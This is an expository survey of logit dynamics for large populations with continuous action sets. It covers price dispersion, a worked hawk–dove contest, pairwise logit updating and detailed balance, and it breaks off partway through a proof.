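# Logit dynamics in large populations with continuous action spaces

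## Large populations, continuous actions and equilibrium

Logit dynamics are differential equations that describe how the distribution of a large population over a set of actions changes over time. Members revise their choices from time to time and favour actions with higher payoffs, but with some randomness. Economists and game theorists use the equations to find out whether the distribution converges, and to what. In many applications the actions form a continuum, such as prices, levels of effort or departure times.

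*The Continuous Logit Dynamic and Price Dispersion* (Lahkar and Riedel, 2014) analyses a market in which many small sellers offer the same good. Each seller picks a price between 0, the cost of supplying the good, and 1, the most any buyer will pay. Some buyers see one price and accept it, while others see two and buy from the cheaper seller. In equilibrium, the sellers spread over a range of prices in exact proportions, and it is not obvious how so many sellers would coordinate on that distribution. If each seller occasionally checks the market and switches to a price that earns a high profit at that moment, the distribution of prices might approach the equilibrium, settle near it, or never stop moving.

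The usual defence of equilibrium is weak in a large population. Game theorists mostly predict a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing action alone, and they defend the prediction by assuming that players are rational and know what the others will do. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, point out that the second assumption becomes more demanding as the number of players grows. A large population allows another defence, which is to show that play reaches equilibrium even when players revise their actions only occasionally and by a simple, short-sighted rule. Short-sightedness is also more plausible in a large population. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, describe players who meet a new anonymous opponent each time and so have little reason to give up payoff today to influence anyone's later behaviour.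 On their preferred reading, players are trying to earn as much as they can rather than to find an equilibrium, which may or may not result.

### Population states and Nash equilibrium

The action space S will usually be the interval [0,1]. A population state is a probability measure μ on S, where μ(A) is the share of players whose action lies in the set A. If 30 per cent of the sellers charge exactly 0.5 and the rest are spread evenly over all prices, then μ({0.5}) = 0.3 and μ([0, 0.2]) = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The state does not identify which players use which actions.

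The payoff function U(x, μ) gives what a player of action x earns when the population state is μ. Each player is so small that a change of action by one of them leaves μ as it was. In the simplest case players meet in random pairs, an action x earns f(x, y) against an action y, and the payoff is the average

U(x, μ) = ∫ f(x, y) μ(dy).

Payoffs can also depend on the state in a nonlinear way, as travel times do on a congested road.

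A contest over a resource makes a convenient example, because everything in it can be worked out by hand. Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, let x in [0,1] be a player's level of aggression. With a resource worth 1 and an injury cost of 4, a player of aggression x who meets one of aggression y earns (1 − y + x)/2 − 2xy. The first term is the chance of getting the resource, and the second is the expected cost of injury. Averaging over opponents whose mean aggression is m gives

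U(x, μ) = (1 − m)/2 + x(1/2 − 2m).

If m is below 1/4, the payoff increases with aggression, so the best action is 1. If m is above 1/4, the best action is 0. At m = 1/4, every action has the same payoff, 3/8.

A state μ is a Nash equilibrium if every action in its support earns the highest available payoff. An action x is in the support if every interval around x, however short, holds a positive share of the players. In the contest, then, the Nash equilibria are exactly the states with mean aggression 1/4. There are infinitely many such states. For example, everybody may play 1/4, or a quarter of the players may play 1 and the others 0.

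Some authors instead define equilibrium using average payoffs. Let E(ν, μ) = ∫ U(x, μ) ν(dx) be the average payoff that a group with distribution ν would earn in a population at μ. Anderson, Sojoudi and Arcak, in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, prove that three conditions are equivalent: no distribution ν has E(ν, μ) above E(μ, μ); no single action earns more than E(μ, μ); and every action in the support earns at least as much as every other action. Their proof applies to payoffs that vary continuously with the action. Continuity matters because if an action in the support earned less than some other action, so would all the actions in a short interval around it. That interval holds a positive share of the players, and moving them to the better action would give a distribution ν with E(ν, μ) above E(μ, μ).

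### Densities, and when two states are close

Many states have a density, a function p with

μ(A) = ∫_A p(x) dx

for every set A. The even spread over [0,1] has density p(x) = 1. In the contest the density p(x) = 3(1 − x)² has mean 1/4 and so describes a Nash equilibrium in which players use every level of aggression.

A state in which everyone takes the same action has no density. If all sellers charge 0.5, the share at that price is 1, but the integral of any function p over a single point is 0. A density can approximate this state by spreading the sellers evenly over an interval of width h around 0.5, where its value is 1/h. As h shrinks to 0, this value grows without limit, and the limiting state is called a point mass. A state that puts only some of its players on a single action, like the 30 per cent at 0.5 above, has no density either. The Cantor distribution has no density even though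 it has no jump of this kind, so Lahkar and Riedel's remark that a state without a density must have such a jump is not quite right. Nothing that follows depends on their remark.

To say that a population converges, one needs a notion of distance between states, and there are two in common use. The total variation distance is

‖μ − ν‖ = sup |∫ g dμ − ∫ g dν|,

where g ranges over all measurable functions with values between −1 and 1. It equals twice the largest difference between μ(A) and ν(A) over all sets A, and for states with densities p and q it is ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx. Its highest possible value for two population states is 2. Weak convergence asks for less. States μₙ converge weakly to μ if the average ∫ g dμₙ tends to ∫ g dμ for every continuous function g.

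For example, suppose all sellers charge 0.5 in one state and 0.5 + ε in another, so each state is a point mass. The total variation distance between the states is 2, the maximum, for every positive ε, because a function g can equal 1 at the first price and −1 at the second. But any fixed continuous g takes nearly the same value at both prices when ε is small, so the second state converges weakly to the first as ε goes to 0. Perkins and Leslie measure weak closeness with a distance that uses only functions g whose maximum absolute value and maximum steepness add up to at most 1. Under this distance, the two states are less than ε apart.

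Loosely, total variation measures what share of players would have to move to turn one state into another, while weak convergence also takes account of how far they would have to move. If 1 per cent of sellers switch from one price to another, the total variation distance between the two states is 0.02, whether they raised their price by a cent or doubled it. Convergence in total variation implies weak convergence, but the converse is false. For example, the distribution of n sellers at n evenly spaced prices in [0,1] converges weakly to the uniform distribution on [0,1] as n grows, but its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 2 for every n, because the set of grid prices has mass 1 under the first distribution and mass 0 under the second.

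### Entropy, relative entropy and Lyapunov functions

Entropy measures how evenly a state spreads over the actions. For a state with density p it is

H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

The even spread over [0,1] has entropy 0, which is the maximum. An even spread over an interval of width h has entropy log h, which is about −2.3 for h = 0.1 and falls without limit as h goes to 0. Perkins and Leslie therefore set the entropy of any state without a density to −∞. With n actions, by contrast, entropy ranges from 0, for a pure action, to log n. Entropy enters the theory because logit choice results when a player picks a probability distribution over actions and is penalized for concentrating it.

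Relative entropy compares two densities:

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx.

Relative entropy D(q‖p) is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p describe the same state. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since the order matters. If q is the even spread over [0, 0.5] and p the even spread over [0, 1], then D(q‖p) = log 2, about 0.69, while D(p‖q) is infinite because p puts players where q has none. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance ‖q − p‖ is at most the square root of 2D(q‖p). In the example, the bound is about 1.18 and the true distance is 1. If relative entropy goes to zero, the total variation distance therefore does too.

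Entropy is not continuous under weak convergence, because it can jump upwards in the limit. For example, if [0,1] is divided into 2n cells of equal width and the density is 2 on every other cell and 0 on the rest, the entropy is −log 2 for every n. As n grows, these states converge weakly to the uniform distribution, whose entropy is 0. Entropy is, however, continuous in total variation as long as the densities stay below a common bound.

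A Lyapunov function is a quantity that only falls, or only rises, along every solution of an equation and stays constant only at rest points. Suppose the population moves towards a fixed state ν according to dμ/dt = ν − μ. The solution is μ(t) = ν + e^(−t)(μ(0) − ν), so the total variation distance to ν shrinks by the factor e^(−t) and is a Lyapunov function. At time 3, about 5 per cent of the initial distance is left. In the logit dynamic, the target changes with the current state, so a different quantity is needed, and whether one exists depends on the game.

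A quantity that always rises and is bounded above must level off, but one still has to show that the state goes to a rest point. With finitely many actions this step is routine because the set of states is compact, meaning that every sequence of states has a subsequence that converges to a state. The set of states over [0,1] is not compact in total variation. For example, the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all at distance 2 from one another, so no subsequence of them converges. They do converge weakly to the point mass at 0, and the set of states over [0,1] is weakly compact. Much of the technical work in this field consists of getting both the compactness that weak convergence provides and the continuity that entropy needs, which total variation provides.

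### Why a continuum is not a large finite set

When actions form an interval, the population state has infinitely many dimensions, and the choice of distance between states determines which disturbances count as small and which payoff functions count as continuous. Replacing the interval with a fine grid removes this dependence. A population with 101 possible prices, for example, has a state made of 101 shares, so the standard theory of ordinary differential equations applies and every reasonable notion of distance leads to the same notion of convergence.

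The price market illustrates the second point. Suppose half of the buyers see one price and half see two, with one buyer per seller overall. If everyone charges 0.8, each seller serves one buyer on average and earns 0.8. If everyone else cuts the price to 0.8 − ε, a seller who stays at 0.8 loses every buyer who sees two prices and earns 0.4, however small ε is. The two states are close in the weak sense, yet the payoff halves, so it is not weakly continuous. In total variation, the two states are as far apart as states can be. Lahkar and Riedel show that the payoff is Lipschitz continuous in this distance, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between states.

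An exact best response may not exist, as in the same example. When everyone charges 0.8, a seller who charges slightly less wins every buyer who compares prices and serves 1.5 buyers on average. The seller's payoff is then 1.5 times the price, which approaches 1.2 as the price approaches 0.8 from below. At a price of 0.8 the payoff drops to 0.8, and at higher prices it is at most 0.5. No price earns 1.2, and every price below 0.8 earns less than some price slightly closer to 0.8. If prices are restricted to a grid, the best response is the next price below 0.8, but it then depends on the grid's spacing. A payoff that is continuous in the action attains its maximum on [0,1], so the problem is particular to games with undercutting or similar jumps in payoffs. Logit choice always avoids the problem because it requires only an average of payoffs over the whole interval. When the noise is small,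 it puts most of the probability on prices just below 0.8.

A grid can also change the equilibria and the long-run behaviour. Lahkar and Riedel note that the price market has a single equilibrium when prices form a continuum and several when they come from a finite list. *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces* (Oechssler and Riedel, 2001) considers the replicator dynamic, in which players copy successful actions that others already use. It shows that even a strict equilibrium, where any departure lowers payoff, may be unstable when there are infinitely many actions. Anderson and colleagues give an example based on the war of attrition, a game in which rivals choose how long to hold out for a prize, where the finite approximations provably converge to equilibrium but the game on the continuum does not. Lahkar and Riedel prove that a fine grid tracks the continuum closely over any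 fixed stretch of time in the price market, but such a result does not establish what happens as time goes to infinity.

### From finite action sets to a continuum

The logit equations grew out of work on learning in games with a few players and a few actions each. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponents' past play. A tiny change in that average can flip the choice from one action to another. To smooth this out, Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps added random shocks to payoffs in 1993. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, studied a rule that makes the probability of each action an exponential function of what the action would have earned against past play, which is the logit form. A player who follows it does nearly as well as the best response to the opponents' overall record, whatever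 the opponents do. (In their later review the parameter β multiplies payoffs inside the exponential, so β is 1/η in terms of the noise level η.)

That guarantee concerns one player's earnings and leaves open whether play converges. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved convergence for several classes of games. They showed that choice under random payoff shocks is equivalent to choice under a suitable fixed penalty for concentrating probability on a few actions, with entropy giving the logit case, and they used that penalty to build Lyapunov functions. They also noted that the process does not converge in a three-player version of matching pennies, a game in which players try to match or mismatch each other's coins. Their 2005 paper extended the approach to large populations whose members revise at random times. All of these results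 are for finite sets of actions.

Perkins and Leslie then extended the logit dynamic to a continuum of actions, as did Lahkar and Riedel, independently and at the same time. Perkins and Leslie studied learning by individual players and proved convergence for two-player zero-sum games and for a class of population games. Lahkar and Riedel started from the population and applied the dynamic to the price market. Earlier work on continuous actions had favoured the replicator dynamic, in which players only copy others. They never adopt an action that nobody uses, so where they end up always depends on where they began. Both pairs had reason to prefer logit choice because it gives every interval of actions some probability. The journal version of Lahkar and Riedel's work, *The logit dynamic for games with continuous strategy sets* (2015), turned from prices to general convergence theorems. These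 hold in total variation, the stronger sense of convergence, provided that the initial state has a bounded density.

In all these models, a player who revises compares all available actions at once, which is demanding when the action space is a continuum. *Generalized pair-wise logit dynamic and its connection to a mean field game* (Yoshioka and Tsujimura, 2024) extends pairwise rules, which already existed for finite action sets, to continuous actions. Under its rule, the player compares the current action with just one alternative and switches at a higher rate the higher the alternative's payoff. Yoshioka and Tsujimura proved that their equation has exactly one solution from every initial state when payoffs are bounded and satisfy a Lipschitz condition, and they applied it to fisheries management in Japan.

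## The logit choice rule and the logit dynamic

The logit dynamic combines a rule for choosing a new action with an assumption about how often players choose. The rule is the solution of a maximisation problem. Suppose a player who faces the population state μ may pick any density q over the action space [0,1] and then draws an action from it. The player maximises

∫ U(x, μ) q(x) dx + η H(q),

which is the average payoff plus the noise level η > 0 times the entropy of q. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality*, interpret such a term as the effort of avoiding mistakes. Choosing evenly over [0,1] takes no effort, and the cost rises without limit as the choice narrows to a single action.

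To solve the problem, let Z = ∫ exp(U(y, μ)/η) dy and define the logit choice density

ℓ(μ)(x) = exp(U(x, μ)/η) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives U(x, μ) = η log ℓ(μ)(x) + η log Z. Putting this expression in place of U turns the player's objective into

η log Z − η D(q‖ℓ(μ)),

where D is relative entropy. The first term does not depend on q, and D is zero if q = ℓ(μ) and positive otherwise, so the logit choice density is the only maximiser. The argument works for any bounded payoff function, including one that jumps.

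The ratio of the density at action x to the density at action y is exp((U(x, μ) − U(y, μ))/η), so it depends only on the payoff difference, measured in units of η. A payoff advantage of η multiplies the density by 2.7, and an advantage of 5η multiplies it by 148. The η in *Graphon Mean-Field Logit Dynamic* (Yoshioka, 2025) and the β in *Nonexchangeable logit dynamics with cost constraints* (Yoshioka and Tanaka, 2026) both stand for what is 1/η here.

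A more familiar derivation of logit choice adds an independent random shock to each action's payoff and has the player choose the action with the highest total. If n actions all have payoff c, the highest total averages c + η log n, which grows without limit as a grid of actions gets finer. In the effort version, the player's maximum is η log Z, which equals c when every action in [0,1] has payoff c. Mattsson and Weibull note this difference in normalisation between the two approaches, and it is one reason to prefer a penalty on a continuum. Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy (2021), in *Generalized Perturbed Best Response Dynamics with a Continuum of Strategies*, knew of no work that used random shocks with continuous actions. They also start from a penalty and allow strongly convex penalties other than entropy.

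Yoshioka and Tanaka put a fixed limit on the player's effort instead of penalizing it. The choice density still has the logit form, but the noise level now depends on the population state, because the same effort gives a different degree of precision when payoffs change. If all actions have the same payoff, no noise level makes the effort reach the limit, so they add a correction term to keep the model well defined.

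### Large noise, small noise and ties

Let R be the gap between the highest and the lowest payoff. The logit choice density then lies between exp(−R/η) and exp(R/η) at every action, so it tends to the uniform density as η goes to infinity. At η = 10R, the density is within about 11 per cent of 1 at every action.

As η goes to zero, the player almost always chooses an action that is nearly optimal. Let u be the highest payoff, and let w be the length of the set of actions that earn more than u − δ. The probability of choosing an action that earns less than u − 2δ is at most exp(−δ/η)/w, which goes to zero with η for every fixed δ > 0. If the payoff is continuous and has one maximiser, the logit choice converges weakly to the point mass at that maximiser. The bound requires w to be positive, which can fail if a single isolated action earns far more than all its neighbours. That action has length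 zero, so a logit player chooses it with probability zero at any noise level.

The logit rule also treats ties differently on a continuum. With finitely many actions, the small-noise limit is an even split over the best responses (*On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games*, 2023). On an interval, the split depends on how flat the payoff is around each best response. Suppose the payoff has two equally high interior peaks, with second derivatives −1 and −4. Near a peak with second derivative −a, the unnormalised logit density is a bell curve whose area is proportional to 1/√a. In the limit, two thirds of the probability therefore goes to the flatter peak and one third to the sharper one. This seems reasonable, because a player who makes small errors loses less at a flat peak.

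The bound on the payoff lost to noise is also different with continuous actions. With n actions, a logit player loses at most η log n on average compared with the best response, and this bound grows without limit as n goes to infinity. But if the payoff changes by at most K per unit of x, the average loss is at most η(1 + log(K/η)) whenever η ≤ K. This follows from comparing the logit density with a uniform density on an interval of width η/K next to the best action.

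The scale used to measure actions also matters. If all levels of aggression have the same payoff, a logit player draws x uniformly and has mean aggression 1/2. If a modeller instead applies the rule to the square of aggression, z = x², the player draws z uniformly and has mean aggression 2/3. Similarly, listing an action twice in a finite set doubles its weight relative to the others. As η goes to zero, the scale stops mattering if there is a single best action, but not if several actions tie for best.

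### Counting players in and out

To get from individual choices to an equation for the population, one counts the players who enter and leave each set of actions. Lahkar and Riedel use a general equation that they credit to Cheung (2014), in *Pairwise comparison dynamics for games with continuous strategy space*. It has two ingredients: a switching rate ρ(x, y, μ) from a current action x to a candidate y, and a measure λ over candidate actions. In a short time dt, a player at x moves into a set A with probability dt ∫_A ρ(x, y, μ) λ(dy). Adding up over all players gives

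dμ(A)/dt = ∫_S ∫_A ρ(y, x, μ) λ(dx) μ(dy) − ∫_A ∫_S ρ(x, y, μ) λ(dy) μ(dx).

The first integral is the inflow into A and the second is the outflow. Moves from one action in A to another appear in both and cancel. When A is the whole action space, inflow equals outflow, so the total share stays at 1.

For finitely many actions, William Sandholm's handbook chapter *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* derives the equation from a model in which each player has a clock that rings at random, independently of the others. Players reconsider their actions only when their own clocks ring. In a very large population the randomness averages out, so the equation describes the expected change.

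For the logit dynamic, let a player switch to y at a rate equal to the logit choice density, ρ(x, y, μ) = ℓ(μ)(y), and let λ be ordinary length. The rate does not depend on x, so the inflow into A is

∫_A ℓ(μ)(y) dy × μ(S) = L(μ)(A),

where L(μ) is the measure with density ℓ(μ). The outflow is

μ(A) × ∫_S ℓ(μ)(y) dy = μ(A),

because a density integrates to 1. The difference is the logit dynamic,

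dμ/dt = L(μ) − μ.

If the state has a density p, the same equation reads dp/dt = ℓ(μ) − p at each action.

Every player thus revises at rate 1, whatever the current action's payoff, so the average wait between revisions is one unit of time. Each revision is a fresh draw from the whole action space. Yoshioka and Tanaka describe a single player's action as staying constant between these random revision times and jumping at each one to a point drawn from the logit density at that moment. The new action does not depend on the old one. A seller who charges the best price is as likely to revise as one who charges the worst, though at low noise the new price will probably be near the best one again. Ignoring the current action in this way is a strong assumption, and pairwise rules relax it.

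The equation also has an integrated form,

μ(t) = e^(−t) μ(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) L(μ(s)) ds.

By time t, a share e^(−t) of the players has not yet revised and still has the initial distribution. The other players' actions are distributed according to the logit choice at the time of their latest revision. If everyone starts at the same action, the point mass at that action shrinks exponentially but never disappears, while the distribution of the players who have revised has a density from the start.

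The rest points, called logit equilibria, are the states with μ = L(μ). At least one exists under mild continuity conditions. Since ℓ(μ) is positive everywhere, every part of the action space has some players using it in any logit equilibrium. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) notes that logit equilibrium is a special case of quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Machine learning researchers study the same type of equation under other names. In *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (2023), for example, two opponents each move towards an entropy-regularised best response to the other.

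### Imitation and exact best response

The replicator dynamic comes from the same accounting equation with a different measure over candidates. In the version that Lahkar and Riedel give, a player at x becomes dissatisfied at rate K − U(x, μ), where K exceeds every payoff, and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. The candidate measure λ is therefore the state μ itself. Writing Ū for the average payoff in the population, the inflow into A is (K − Ū) μ(A) and the outflow is K μ(A) − ∫_A U(x, μ) μ(dx). Their difference is

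dμ(A)/dt = ∫_A (U(x, μ) − Ū) μ(dx).

K no longer appears, and the share of an action grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The right-hand side is zero whenever μ(A) = 0, so a population in which everyone takes the same action never changes. Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, in *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics*, prove that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator dynamic, but the converse fails for this reason. The logit dynamic, by contrast, reaches every interval of actions from any start, but its rest points are in general only close to Nash equilibria.

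Exact best response replaces L(μ) with a distribution over the actions with the highest payoff. If several actions tie for the highest payoff, the equation permits several directions of motion from the same state. If no action attains a highest payoff, as in the price market, the equation gives no direction. Logit choice always gives exactly one direction, but it adds a parameter, η, that the modeler has to choose or estimate.

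### The contest over a resource, worked through

The contest of Perkins and Leslie is a continuous version of the hawk–dove game, and it shows all of these differences in numbers. Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of injury. When mean aggression is m, the payoff is linear in a player's own aggression x, with slope (V − Cm)/2. Dividing by the noise level gives

k = (V − Cm)/(2η),

and the logit choice density is proportional to exp(kx). It depends on the population only through m. Its own mean is

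M(k) = 1/(1 − exp(−k)) − 1/k,

with M(0) = 1/2. Multiplying dp/dt = ℓ(μ) − p by x and integrating reduces the whole infinite-dimensional system to one equation for the mean:

dm/dt = M(k) − m.

Perkins and Leslie use V = 1, C = 4 and η = 0.005, so k = 100 − 400m. At a rest point, m = M(100 − 400m). Because M increases with k, the right-hand side falls as m rises, so the equation has at most one solution. The solution is m ≈ 0.2586, slightly above the Nash mean of 0.25. There k ≈ −3.42, and M(−3.42) = −0.0338 + 0.2924 = 0.2586.

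Suppose now that mean aggression starts at 0.8. Numerical integration gives the path below.

| Time | Share of players yet to revise | Mean aggression m | k | Mean of new choices M(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.800 | −220 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.488 | −95.2 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.305 | −22.0 | 0.045 |
| 1.25 | 29% | 0.262 | −4.66 | 0.205 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 0.259 | −3.43 | 0.258 |

At first, revising players choose almost no aggression because the payoff falls steeply in x, so the mean m falls nearly as fast as e^(−t). Their average payoff is only about 0.005 below that of the best response, a gap equal to the noise level η. As m nears 1/4, the payoff flattens, new choices spread out, and the mean stops falling. Close to the rest point, the gap between m and 0.2586 shrinks at a rate of about 21 per unit of time. This rate is 1 + (C/(2η)) × Var, where C/(2η) = 400 and Var, the variance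 of the logit density, is about 0.05.

The distribution settles much more slowly than its mean. At time 1.5 the mean is within 0.0001 of its final value, yet 22 per cent of the players have never revised. If all of them started at exactly 0.8, the total variation distance to equilibrium is still at least 0.44. Their high aggression offsets the low aggression of the early revisers, so the mean hardly moves while both groups redraw. From then on the logit choice is practically constant, and the remaining difference between the state and its limit shrinks by the factor e^(−t). From any initial state, the mean converges, so the logit choice converges, and the state converges to the same limit. This proves that the logit dynamic converges globally in this game, without using a Lyapunov function.

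The limit has the density

p(x) = 3.54 exp(−3.42x),

which falls from 3.54 at x = 0 to 0.12 at x = 1. About 85 per cent of the players have aggression below 1/2. Perkins and Leslie compare this tilt with the ordinary hawk–dove game, where three quarters of the population play dove. Payoffs in the logit equilibrium differ little, from 0.371 for the least aggressive players to 0.354 for the most aggressive. That gap of 0.017 is still more than three times η, which is enough to make the density 30 times as high at one end as at the other.

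None of the infinitely many Nash equilibria is a rest point at these parameter values. They all have a mean of 1/4, where k is 0, so logit players who revise choose uniformly. Their choices have a mean of 1/2, so mean aggression initially rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. It stops rising once the payoff penalty for aggression offsets the pull towards uniform choice. Perkins and Leslie note that the uniform distribution is both a Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium only when C = 2V.

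Less noise brings the equilibrium mean closer to 1/4. The mean is about 0.438 for η = 0.5, 0.312 for η = 0.05 and 0.259 for η = 0.005. As η goes to zero, k tends to the solution of M(k) = 1/4, which is about −3.59, and the logit equilibria converge to the density proportional to exp(−3.59x). This is the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. Small noise therefore selects one of the infinitely many Nash equilibria, but it would select a different one if aggression were measured on another scale. For this reason, the uniqueness of the logit equilibrium is weak evidence that a real population would reach it.

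The replicator dynamic and exact best response give the same long-run mean, but neither determines a unique distribution. Under the replicator dynamic, the density at any time is the initial density multiplied by exp(cx) and rescaled, where c changes over time. If the initial population has players on both sides of 1/4, c converges to the value that makes the mean exactly 1/4. A uniform start leads to the density proportional to exp(−3.59x), and other starts lead to other Nash equilibria. If nobody starts below 0.5, however, the mean can never fall below 0.5. Under exact best response, everyone who revises while m exceeds 1/4 chooses zero aggression, so a mean of 0.8 falls to 1/4 at time log 3.2 ≈ 1.16. After that, all actions give the same payoff. Revising players must keep the mean at 1/4, since any deviation would immediately make 0 or 1 the only best response, but their choices are otherwise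 undetermined.

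## Pairwise updating against a single alternative

In the pairwise logit dynamic of Yoshioka and Tsujimura, a player needs only the payoffs of their current action and one randomly drawn alternative, rather than the payoffs of all actions in [0,1].

### The equation, term by term

As in the logit dynamic, each player revises at rate 1. At a revision, a player whose current action is x draws a candidate y uniformly from [0,1] and switches to it with probability

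a(x, y, μ) = 1 / (1 + exp((U(x, μ) − U(y, μ))/η)).

If the two actions have equal payoffs, the player accepts the candidate with probability 1/2. The probability is 0.73 if the candidate's payoff is η higher and 0.27 if it is η lower. For differences of 5η, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007. When the noise η is very large, the player accepts any candidate with probability close to 1/2.

The population equation follows from the general accounting equation, with a as the switching rate and ordinary length as the measure over candidates:

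dμ(A)/dt = ∫_A (∫_S a(z, x, μ) μ(dz)) dx − ∫_A r(x, μ) μ(dx),

where

r(x, μ) = ∫_S a(x, y, μ) dy.

The inflow term adds up, for each action x in A, the players at every other action z, weighted by the probability that they would accept x. In the outflow term, the exit rate r(x, μ) is the probability that a player at x accepts a candidate, averaged over all candidates. If the state has a density p, the equation becomes

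dp(x)/dt = ∫ a(z, x, μ) p(z) dz − r(x, μ) p(x).

Under the logit dynamic, the inflow into x is ℓ(μ)(x), which depends on the population only through payoffs. Under pairwise updating, the inflow also depends directly on which actions players currently use. An action with a middling payoff attracts many players when most of the population uses low-payoff actions and few when most uses high-payoff actions, even if each action's payoff is the same in both cases.

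If all actions have the same payoff, every a is 1/2 and the equation reduces to dp/dt = (1 − p)/2. This is the logit dynamic at half speed, because players turn down half of their candidates.

The population can never settle on a single action. Players leave any given action at a positive rate, but a uniform draw hits that exact action with probability zero, so a point mass shrinks without being replenished. Yoshioka and Tsujimura list this as a limitation of their model, since the replicator dynamic can come to rest with everyone at one action. How much it matters depends on η, because with little noise a rest point can have nearly all players in a very short interval.

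### The path of a single player

The same equation describes the path of one player. A player at x stays there for an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/r(x, μ), and then jumps to a new action drawn from the density a(x, y, μ)/r(x, μ). Yoshioka and Tsujimura identify the population equation with the equation for the distribution of such a jump process. Unusually, the jump rates depend on the distribution itself, because payoffs do.

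Their model of anglers on the Hii River in Japan gives a concrete case. The action x is how often an angler visits, with at most one visit per day. A visit costs a daily fee plus a surcharge that rises with the mean visiting rate m, and its benefit grows with the size of the fish. At their baseline parameters and with fully grown fish, the payoff is

U(x, μ) = √x − (1 + m)x/2.

At η = 0.1, one of the two noise levels Yoshioka and Tsujimura use, an angler who visits at rate 0.8 and draws 0.2 as a candidate switches with probability 0.19 if hardly anyone else fishes (m near 0). The probability is 0.82 if everyone else comes daily (m = 1). Each angler's jump rates therefore change as the others change their habits. Yoshioka and Tsujimura compute solutions by dividing [0,1] into N cells, which turns the jump process into a Markov chain on N actions whose transition rates still depend on the population.

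To see how the exit rate varies with the current action, suppose that U(x) = x, whatever the others do, and η = 0.25. The exit rate is then

r(x) = η log[(1 + exp((1 − x)/η)) / (1 + exp(−x/η))].

| Current action x | Exit rate | Mean wait before a move | Chance that the next action exceeds 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 84% |

Under the logit dynamic, all three rows would show an exit rate of 1, a mean wait of 1 and a chance of 88 per cent. Under the pairwise rule, players with good actions stay in place about five times as long as players with bad ones. But a player who leaves the worst action makes a poor jump on average, because almost any candidate is better than 0 and the player accepts most of them. If everyone starts at 0, the average payoff initially rises by 0.45 per unit of time under the pairwise rule, compared with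 0.77 under the logit dynamic.

The pairwise rule requires players to know less, but they must still know the candidate action's payoff before trying it. A seller who can see the other sellers' prices can easily work out the profit at a new price, but the payoff is harder to know in advance for someone who learns about an action only by taking it.

### Origins in games with finitely many actions

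*Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2015) contains the finite version of the rule and is one of the works from which Yoshioka and Tsujimura take it. A revising player draws a candidate from the n − 1 other actions with equal probability and applies the logit rule only to that action and the current one. With two actions, this is the full logit rule. With more actions on an even grid, an interval holding a fifth of them contains the candidate about a fifth of the time, so the draw approaches the uniform draw of the continuous model as the grid is refined.

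Engineers use a closely related rule, binary log-linear learning, to coordinate groups of robots and other machines. In ordinary log-linear learning, one player at a time revises by the full logit rule while the others keep their actions. In the binary form, the revising player compares their last action with a single random candidate. *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) credits the ordinary form to Lawrence Blume's 1993 work and the binary form to Gürdal Arslan and colleagues in 2007.

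The binary form is useful when a player's current action limits which actions it can choose next, as when a robot can move only to a neighbouring position. Applying the full logit rule to just the permitted actions can lead the group to the wrong outcome. Suppose two players always receive the same payoff. The first chooses U or D, and the second chooses from the row L, M, R but can move only one step at a time.

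| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The best outcome is (D, L), with a payoff of 10. To get there from (U, R), the second player has to move from R to M, losing 9, and then from M to L. Under the full logit rule, the second step is also a mistake, because R is available again and its payoff is 9 higher than L's. The probability of the whole transition is of order exp(−18/η). The reverse transition needs only one mistake, a switch from D to U that lowers the payoff by 10, so its probability is of order exp(−10/η). When the noise is small, the pair therefore spends nearly all its time at (U, R).

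Comparing one candidate at a time corrects this. A player at M who draws L as the candidate compares two payoffs of 0 and moves with probability 1/2. The probability of reaching the best outcome is now of order exp(−9/η), while the probability of returning is still of order exp(−10/η), so the pair spends nearly all its time at (D, L). *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) examines more generally how far one can relax the assumptions behind log-linear learning and still have play concentrate on such best outcomes.

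### Both logit dynamics have the same rest points

The pairwise rule and the full logit rule move a population along different paths, but a short derivation shows that they stop at the same states. For any two actions,

a(x, y, μ) / a(y, x, μ) = exp((U(y, μ) − U(x, μ))/η).

This is also the ratio of the logit choice density at y to the density at x. It follows that

ℓ(μ)(x) a(x, y, μ) = ℓ(μ)(y) a(y, x, μ).

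At a logit equilibrium, the population's density is ℓ(μ), so the left side is the flow of players from x to y and the right side is the flow from y to x. The two flows cancel for every pair of actions, a property that physicists call detailed balance. Every logit equilibrium is therefore a rest point of the pairwise logit dynamic.

For the converse, suppose that μ is a rest point of the pairwise logit dynamic and that the gap R between the highest and lowest payoff at μ is finite. The exit rate is then at least 1/(1 + exp(R/η)) at every action. A set of length zero has no inflow, so at a rest point it has no outflow either, and because the exit rate is positive it holds no players. The state therefore has a density p. At almost every action, p equals the inflow divided by the exit rate, so p is bounded. Now let

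g(x) = p(x)/ℓ(μ)(x) and w(x, y) = ℓ(μ)(x) a(x, y, μ).

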